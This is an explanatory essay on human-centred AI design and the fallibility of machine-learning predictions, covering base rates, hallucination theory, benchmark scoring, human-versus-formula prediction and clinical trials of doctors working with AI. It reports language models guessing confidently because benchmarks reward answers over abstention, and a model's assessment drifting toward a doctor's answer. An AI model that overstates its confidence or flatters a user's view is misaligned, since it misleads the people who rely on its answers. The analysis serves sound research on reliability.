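# Human-centred AI design: should machine learning predictions be treated as infallible?

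## What is a machine learning prediction, and how can it be wrong?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, a bank may want to know which loan applicants will fail to repay. It gathers the files of past borrowers, records whether each one repaid, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function, called the model, until the model's outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. The bank then feeds in a new applicant's file, and the model's output is a prediction. A prediction can be about a future event, such as whether the applicant will repay, or an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has a tumour today.

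Many such models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a decision. A bank might give a loan applicant a score of 0.3, for example, and refuse anyone who scores above its threshold. Where the bank sets the threshold depends on which mistake it considers worse. A false positive is a false alarm (here, turning away a sound borrower), and a false negative is a missed case (lending to someone who never repays). Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The bank could avoid both mistakes only if the scores completely separated borrowers who would repay from those who wouldn't.

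A score works as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with weather forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Even a calibrated model should be wrong on one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence.

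Human-centred AI is an approach to design that aims to extend human abilities and keep people in control of, and responsible for, automated systems. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares its rise with the 1980s, when engineers designed computers mainly for experts and a movement for human-centred design emerged in response. Xu also writes that an AI system's output is probabilistic and depends on context, unlike the deterministic, predictable output of conventional software. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who has proposed a framework for combining high automation with human control, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* that many champions of autonomous machines assume the machine will get things right. He says the discovery of algorithmic bias broke that belief in perfectibility.

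The bank can treat a score as infallible, as authoritative but fallible, or as advisory. If the bank treats it as infallible, the loan officer cannot overrule it and the applicant has nobody to complain to. An authoritative but fallible score stands by default, as a referee's call does, but everyone accepts that some scores are wrong and there is a way to correct them. An advisory score is one piece of evidence that a person considers when making the decision.

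Hardly anyone claims that machine learning predictions are literally infallible, and developers publish error rates for their own products. But people do defend practices that leave no room for error. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), a review of Shneiderman's book, describes how designers tend to leave out the features that would let a person override a system as it becomes highly accurate, reasoning that people make plenty of mistakes themselves and that few users would bother to learn the controls. Both reasons may well be true, and neither requires the model to be perfect. But leaving out the override means treating every output as infallible, even when the developer publishes error rates. Whether that is acceptable depends on how predictions fail.

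### Where errors come from

Some outcomes cannot be determined from the data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with pet photos. An algorithm trained on millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog" will learn to sort them reliably. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, even the most advanced algorithm will make errors, because the photos do not show when a pet was born. Loan default falls between these cases. A borrower's income and debts help predict repayment, but the loan file cannot show a divorce or factory closure that will happen next year. More data and larger models reduce the part of the error that a model can learn to avoid, but not the rest.

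Other errors come from the training examples. Xu lists small training sets and biased data among the main limits of current AI. A bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent money, so its data don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and fitting the model more carefully can't fix that. Rare situations cause a similar problem. Shneiderman gives the example of a Tesla that drove into a white truck because the car's software could not distinguish the truck from the sky. He grants that engineers will learn from such crashes and that cars will get safer, but he objects that standard machine learning copes badly with exceptional events. His criticism is fair, because a model can perform very well on average and still be close to useless on a kind of case that appeared only twice in its training data.

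A subtler error comes from what the examples measure. Nobody can record illness, crime or merit directly, so data sets use related measures, such as medical spending, arrests or a manager's rating, and the model learns to predict those instead. Suppose police patrol one district twice as heavily as another. The same amount of crime will lead to more arrests there, so a model that predicts arrests correctly will be wrong about crime. Ordinary testing does not catch this error because developers test the model on more of the same records.

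Predictions can also become wrong when the world changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on, and Google Flu Trends is a well-known example. Google began the project in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from search queries, such as those about tissues and flu medicines. According to Shneiderman in Issues in Science and Technology, the predictions worked for a while. Over time, people came to use search engines in new ways, Google revised its search algorithms in response, and the predictions failed so embarrassingly that Google shut down the website and the project.

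This could happen without any fault inside the model, because searches were only a proxy for flu, and a proxy that tracks flu one winter may stop doing so a few years later. Google's own engineers caused part of the change. Shneiderman takes the episode to show that machine learning repeats the past, including its mistakes. That is perhaps a little strong, since refitting a model on new data can correct some of the errors. But somebody has to notice the errors first, and for that they need a count of flu cases that does not come from the search engine.

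### A test that is right 95% of the time

Even when the examples are representative, the measure is sound and the world is stable, the threshold still determines how many of the remaining errors are false alarms and how many are missed cases. For a person who receives an alarm, the chance that it is false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted condition is present.

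Suppose 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill, take a test that flags 90% of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the healthy (its specificity).

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test gives the right result for 9,495 people (90 ill and 9,405 healthy), or about 95%, but only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are true. Because the healthy group is 99 times the size of the ill group, even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than true ones. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. A test that declared everybody healthy would be right in 99% of cases but would find none of the ill people.

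The 15% depends on both the test and how common the illness is among the people tested. If the same test is given to 10,000 people of whom 10% are ill, it produces 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three are true. A clinic that moves a screening tool from a specialist ward to the general public therefore changes how likely an alarm is to be true, even if the software stays the same.

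A stricter threshold would make a larger share of alarms true, but the test would miss more ill people. Suppose it lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 99%. In the population with 1% ill, there would be 70 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 41% of alarms would be true, but the test would miss 30 ill people instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how bad a needless follow-up is compared with an untreated illness, which these calculations don't measure.

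The test's two results should also be treated differently. When the original test gives no alarm, it is right 99.9% of the time, so a clinic could reasonably accept that result by default. An alarm is a reason to test again. A clinic that starts treatment after a single alarm, because the test is "95% accurate", will treat more than five healthy people for each ill one.

### Why language models state falsehoods

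A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also makes predictions, though its output does not look like a prediction. In a first stage called pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text so that it predicts each next word from the words before it. The model produces sentences and pages by repeating this prediction. The training text provides examples of fluent language but does not label statements as true or false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from such a model a hallucination.

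In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer without expressing any doubt.

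One might blame errors in the training text, and those surely contribute. Kalai and colleagues prove something less obvious, that pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their method is to turn generation into a yes-or-no problem of the kind discussed above. Split all plausible texts into a valid set $V$ and an erroneous set $E$. Make up a pile in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from $E$, and ask of each item whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns every text a probability. Set the threshold at $1/|E|$ and count a text as valid if its probability is higher. The result is

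$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it misclassifies items in the pile ("iiv" abbreviates "is it valid"), and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between how much probability the model and the training text each give to texts above the threshold.

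The factor of two comes from considering each kind of misclassification separately. A false text passes as valid only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates it at more than twice its share of the pile. True texts that are misclassified fall below this threshold. They make up some share of real writing, and a calibrated model must place about the same share of its own output below the threshold. True texts can account for very little of that output, because each gets a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and errors far outnumber them (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones). The rest of that output must be false.

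A pretrained model will generate falsehoods wherever it cannot tell true from false, and that depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays do not. For these facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb that the share of hallucinations should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the fraction of a sample seen only once. It also fits the observation that models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text.

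The full theorem is weaker than the simple rule because it also subtracts $2/364$ for birthdays, a term $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples, and $\delta$. The first two corrections reduce the 20% by about one percentage point with a billion examples and by more than twelve with a million.

The theorem also doesn't explain every error. Published works are cited in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet language models have been notorious for producing false ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest another cause, that neural networks are poorly suited to storing titles. Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor fit between model and task, because models process text in chunks called tokens rather than in letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave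 answers as high as 7.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the later papers build, contains no notion of truth as such. In that framework, a "fact" is whatever belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The 2025 and 2026 papers define errors more flexibly and can treat them simply as false statements. Still, the gap between what is found in the text and what is true is another case of the stand-in problem, at the scale of the whole internet.

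A finished model could still avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything, and developers train models further after pretraining partly to curb hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods survive this training because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" has none. If an error instead loses $L$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which beats a blank only if $p > L/(1+L)$. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, any guess that might be right scores better on average than a blank. Kalai and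 colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but when it gave an answer, it was right only about one time in five, compared with more than two in five for GPT-5-mini.

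Kalai and colleagues also tested a crude safeguard on four leading models of the time. They had each model answer a question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed, and they withheld the answer if the two disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from roughly 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

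Exam incentives probably explain only part of why models guess. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question itself, the models withheld more answers as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered. Telling a trained model the penalty does not undo its training, and changing the training seems to do more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments, including some on mathematics problems, in which a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the general account but shifts some of the responsibility to developers, including OpenAI, where Kalai and most of his co-authors worked.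 Developers do not control the public leaderboards, but they do control what they reward in their own training.

### How often language models are wrong now

Error rates have fallen, but their meaning depends on how they are calculated. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall across fields such as law, health and software, reports a highest accuracy of 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a lowest hallucination rate of 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not the share of all its answers that are false.

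The share of false answers can be estimated from the benchmark's net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 46 means that about 22% of all its answers were false. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the net ranking with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%, so about 59% of its answers were right and under 5% were wrong. The Claude model suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who means to act on the answers without checking them, which the accuracy column alone does not show.

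Models did considerably worse a year earlier. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at its high setting, so about half of all its answers were false. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that four of 40 models scored above zero, and that the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise in the best score from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress.

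Access to a search engine reduces errors on recall questions like these but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming and follows each with two more turns of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of references that failed a check for existence from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, and a reader who only checks that the link works will miss these errors.

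The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports on a BMJ Open study that rated half of chatbots' answers to 50 medical questions as "problematic", a category that covers more than false answers.

Distribution shift also causes errors in everyday use, because facts change after training ends. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted familiar misinformation. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave a weekly asylum allowance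 of £8.86, which had been out of date since June 2025. Some correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days but wrongly to 2022 on others.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the tone was a worse problem than the mistakes, because correct answers, outdated answers and accounts of things that have not happened yet are all worded with the same confidence. A loan officer can ask to see the score behind a refusal, but a chatbot's reader usually gets a fluent sentence without a score.

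## When is it better to follow the prediction than a person's judgement?

A model's errors are a reason not to use it only if the person deciding instead would make fewer. A bank that distrusts its model's scores still has to decide who gets a loan, and its loan officers make mistakes too. Psychologists began comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas long before machine learning became common, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

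### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the information about a person and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk can produce the prediction by applying a fixed formula, based on past cases, to the information. Meehl gathered about twenty studies, on matters such as success in training and whether prisoners would break parole, and in nearly all of them the formula matched or beat the experts.

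*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, compared the predictions of experts and formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly ahead in between a third and almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly ahead in only 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, which favour the formula because it is cheaper to use. The formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. The experts also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting the person gives the expert an edge.

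A formula with a handful of inputs can beat a trained professional, partly because it is consistent. It produces the same result for the same file every time, but a loan officer may judge an application differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, and this variation adds error because it has nothing to do with the applicant. The formula also weights each input by how well it predicted past outcomes. A loan officer sees far fewer borrowers than the formula's data covers and may not hear about a default until years later, if at all.

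However, these studies score formulas and people against a recorded outcome, which is a weakness when the record is a poor measure of what we care about. Arrests, for example, are a poor measure of crime, so a person who correctly judges who will commit a crime can look wrong. The case for following the formula is therefore strongest where the recorded outcome is what we care about, as with loan repayment. Meehl also compared only ways of combining information, and somebody still has to examine the patient and notice what is worth recording.

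### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have much effect on a formula based on past cinema trips, but a professor who has just broken his leg almost certainly won't go.

Hardly anyone disputes that a person should override a prediction when they know of a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model doesn't take into account. The dispute is about how often people are right when they think they have found one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten cases involve a real broken leg, and the model gets all ten wrong. It is right in 90% of the others. A reviewer spots all ten broken legs, but she also overrides 50 ordinary cases that look special to her. The model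 was right in about 45 of those and wrong in about five. In total she corrects about 15 errors and introduces about 45, so the decisions are worse than if she had followed every prediction.

With yes-or-no predictions, overriding the model improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. An organisation can partly check this by recording overrides and their outcomes. A bank, for example, can check only the overrides that led to a loan, because it can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

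One sensible rule is to let people override a prediction only because of a fact that is directly relevant to the outcome and that someone else could verify. A leg in plaster would justify an override, but an officer's impression that an applicant seemed evasive would not. The studies that included interviews suggest that such impressions may make predictions worse.

### Why people reject good predictions and accept bad ones

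People sometimes reject a model's predictions even after seeing that they are better than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the actual results. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

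One plausible reason is that people expect machines to be perfect, but forgive a person's mistakes more easily because the person might learn from them. If so, treating predictions as infallible can also lead people to use them too little, because they lose trust in the model after its first visible mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reports that in some studies clinicians' trust similarly fell sharply after they saw an error, although the system was still performing within its expected range.

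Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. The same advice influenced them more when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

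The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it fail, whereas Logg's had not seen theirs fail and were mostly comparing it with strangers. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni describes both, saying that AI has had too much influence on sentencing decisions in courts and that he has seen doctors discount its output too heavily. Many people make both errors, and how much harm each does depends on how often the person and the model are wrong in different cases.

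### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model is right in 900 and the person in 800.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

They give the same answer in 780 cases, of which 740 are right. In the other 220 they disagree, and the person has to choose. Let $a$ be the share of good advice that the person accepts, out of the 160 cases where only the model is right. Let $b$ be the share of bad advice that the person rejects, out of the 60 where only the person is right. If they keep every answer they agree on, their number of right answers together is

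$$740 + 160a + 60b$$

A person who accepts 90% of the good advice and rejects half of the bad advice gets 740 + 144 + 30 = 914 cases right, more than the model alone. If the person accepts only 80% of the good advice, the total falls to 898, which is fewer than the model alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" when a person and a model together get more cases right than either would alone. Here, they could get at most 960 right, because both are wrong in 40 cases.

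The same rule about overrides applies. In the first case, the person overrides the model 46 times, of which 30 are right. In the second, the person overrides it 62 times, of which 30 are right and 32 are wrong. The person spots bad advice equally well in both cases but rejects too much good advice in the second. Below $a = 0.625$, the person and model together cannot do better than the model alone, even if the person catches all of its correctable errors.

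Suppose the person cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts a share $r$ of the model's advice when they disagree with it. Then $a = r$, $b = 1 - r$, and the total is $800 + 100r$. Someone who accepts half the advice gets 850, which is better than working alone but worse than the model. No value of $r$ beats the model. Complementarity therefore requires the person to tell right predictions from wrong ones at least some of the time. Experiments that plant wrong advice are designed to measure that ability.

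### What happens when people and models work together

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from two analyses by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converted their results to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

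Across 370 effect sizes, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This would be expected if people took some of a better model's advice but were not very good at telling which parts were wrong.

The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person made things worse where the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but the two together outperformed either alone where the person was better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds from photographs, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. People would have achieved the same hotel result by siding with the AI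 in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. Random choices could not have produced the bird result, because the combined accuracy was higher than that of either the people or the AI alone.

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may well be true, but the result can also be explained without any change in people's habits. Suppose someone accepts 60% of good advice and rejects 80% of bad advice. With the model above, which is right in 900 cases, the two together get 884 right, fewer than the model alone. If the person is instead right in 900 cases and the model in 800, the same habits give 740 + 36 + 128 = 904, more than the person alone. Leaning towards one's own opinion loses more correct answers when the model is the better of the two.

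The effect of combining a person with an AI also depended on the type of task. The average effect was negative in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). It was positive in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it was not significantly different from zero. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance.

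These results are not enough to conclude that organisations should always pick either a person or a model. The benchmark in each experiment is whichever of the two did better alone, and an organisation may not know beforehand which that will be. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also makes the benchmark look slightly better than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should also produce losses where the person was better, and combinations made gains there. A more serious problem is that the experiments differed enormously and may not resemble ordinary work. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor a model can do alone.

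The second analysis covers a newer technology, generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results. As of October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Better models have not eliminated that shortfall, and there is no obvious reason why they should. As a model improves, a person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to override a right answer.

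The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss to −0.20. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small. The analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, which supports the earlier suggestion, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain the improvement.

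### Doctors, models and both

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons between predictions and human judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group, yet the doctors who could use it gained almost nothing from it.

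Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this by changing how doctors used the model. They set up a version of GPT-4, now several generations old, to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy doctors took part, with the same kind of cases and scoring. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after forming their own view and 85% when they consulted it first. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract.

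So better design recovered most of the gain that the earlier trial had missed, but the results did not show that the doctors added anything to the model. The model's score did not differ significantly from either group's, and it came from only 30 answers. When doctors used the model's advice to revise their own first answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The transcripts also suggested that when the model had already received the doctor's answer, its supposedly independent assessment drifted towards that answer, which would make it less able to correct the doctor's mistakes.

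A study of 227 radiologists suggests that the main problem is relying too little on predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team found that a model outperformed 78% of the radiologists at reading chest X-rays on one standard measure. Showing them the model's output did not improve their average performance because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, while uncertain predictions did harm. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the model read the cases it is confident about and showing its output to doctors only when they are unsure.

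A formula can also combine the person's judgement with the model's prediction. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, doctors gave a diagnosis and a confidence score for scans of fetal brains, and the system took a weighted average of their confidence scores and the model's probabilities. The model got 70% of the weight with junior doctors and 50% with senior ones. Senior doctors alone were right 96.8% of the time, the model 97% and the two together 98.1%. This is Meehl's statistical method with the expert's opinion as one of the inputs, and it means the doctor doesn't have to decide when to follow the model. But the comparison used only 100 cases, so a gap of one percentage point is about one case, and the figures do not all come from the same set of scans.

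Other recent results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of cases with AI help, up from 62.3% without it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors' accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with a standard answer from a language model and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither gain was statistically significant.

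Models sometimes diagnose patients much more accurately than doctors when both work from the same notes. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports on a Harvard study of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. With the information available on arrival, OpenAI's o1 model was right 67% of the time and doctors 50–55%. With more detail, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%. But the model worked only from notes that a person had written, and it could not see how a patient looked or behaved.

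mindbodygreen's *Having AI at Your Fingertips Doesn't Mean Better Medical Choices* describes a trial in which 1,298 people read common medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and where to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, chatbots identified relevant conditions in nearly 95% of cases. But people using the chatbots were less likely to name the right condition than people relying on their usual sources, and no better at deciding where to go. Some left out details the chatbot needed, and others missed or misunderstood the important part of its answer. The 95% figure is therefore for chatbots given a complete description of the problem, which a worried person at home may not be able to provide.

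These trials help explain why reviews of the same field can sound so different. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that growing evidence shows doctors and AI do better together than either does alone. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of their 140 studies reported positive results, but that count includes results such as user acceptance and time saved, and they caution against reading it as an estimate of how effective the systems are. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared doctors with and without AI, only 36 reported how the AI did alone. Without that result, a study can show that AI helps doctors, but not that doctors using AI do better than the AI alone.

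Reviews that apply the stricter test are less encouraging. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside the case than when they made a judgement first. Fitton's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* quotes the analysis's abstract, which adds that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. That fits the 1,000-case example, because a less accurate person makes more errors for the model to correct.

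Agreement with clinicians can overstate a model's value, because the clinicians may be wrong. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews evidence on remote consultations. In the largest study it covers, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included the clinician's final diagnosis in 84.2% of visits. The review found the AI most useful for suggesting possibilities and avoiding omissions, and less useful when clinicians had to reconcile contradictory information or decide how urgently to act. It rated the evidence of a benefit as low-certainty.

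When a diagnosis is well defined and all the facts are written down, a strong model will often be more accurate than the average doctor. Doctors are more likely to have an advantage in gathering the facts, including rare ones that should override a prediction, than in weighing them. Few of these studies followed patients long enough to show whether more accurate diagnoses led to better health.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

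*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part in a decision if always following the AI would give better results and no ethical or legal considerations are relevant. Many important decisions do involve such considerations, and accuracy alone doesn't determine who should make them.

Suppose a model could identify from people's driving records, with 95% accuracy, who broke the speed limit last month. A police force that fined everyone the model identified might make fewer mistakes than officers with speed cameras do. Most people would still object. A fined driver would have no evidence about what she did on a particular road to dispute, because the fine would be based on her resemblance to other drivers.

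An applicant who is refused a loan can reasonably ask for the reasons and for a way to challenge them, even though a refusal is less serious than a punishment and the bank has to rely on some forecast. She can correct an error in her recorded income only if she learns that income counted against her. She may also know a decisive fact that neither the model nor the loan officer has, such as a signed contract for a new job. An appeal is partly a way to find such facts, and the person affected is often best placed to report them.

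Appeals can also make decisions less accurate. If reviewers give in to whoever argues most persistently, they will overturn many correct predictions, and articulate applicants will do better than equally creditworthy ones who don't complain. The bank should therefore check the results of appeals as it checks the model's predictions. Even if appeals didn't improve accuracy, the bank could still owe applicants a hearing, because they have to live with the decision and the bank has to answer for it.

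Keeping a person formally in charge does not guarantee this. Strong and colleagues found 13 papers that left responsibility with the clinician, and two that pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. A doctor may then have to answer for a choice that others largely shaped, and the patient may get no better explanation than the doctor received. Only 11 of the 140 studies proposed ways to contest or override the AI in routine use.

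Human review can also lose right answers, and people who favour it should say how many they are willing to lose. In the 1,000-case example, a reviewer who accepts 80% of good advice and rejects half of the bad ends up with two fewer right answers than the model alone. That seems a small loss in exchange for loan decisions that somebody can explain and change. A reviewer who accepts or rejects advice at random ends up with 50 fewer. If those 50 are missed cancers, a patient could reasonably prefer to keep the model's answer, provided she can ask for a second look.

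## What do people do when the prediction is wrong?

A loan officer who can override a model is a safeguard only if she notices the model's errors. Researchers test whether people notice such errors by giving them advice that contains known mistakes, often planted, and checking how their answers change.

### How researchers measure reliance

People who often agree with a model don't necessarily rely on it. A doctor and a model may both report a tumour because there is one. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance from agreement by having people answer a question, see the model's advice and then answer again. They took the method from older research on how people use advice from one another. With a yes-or-no question, four outcomes are informative.

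| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

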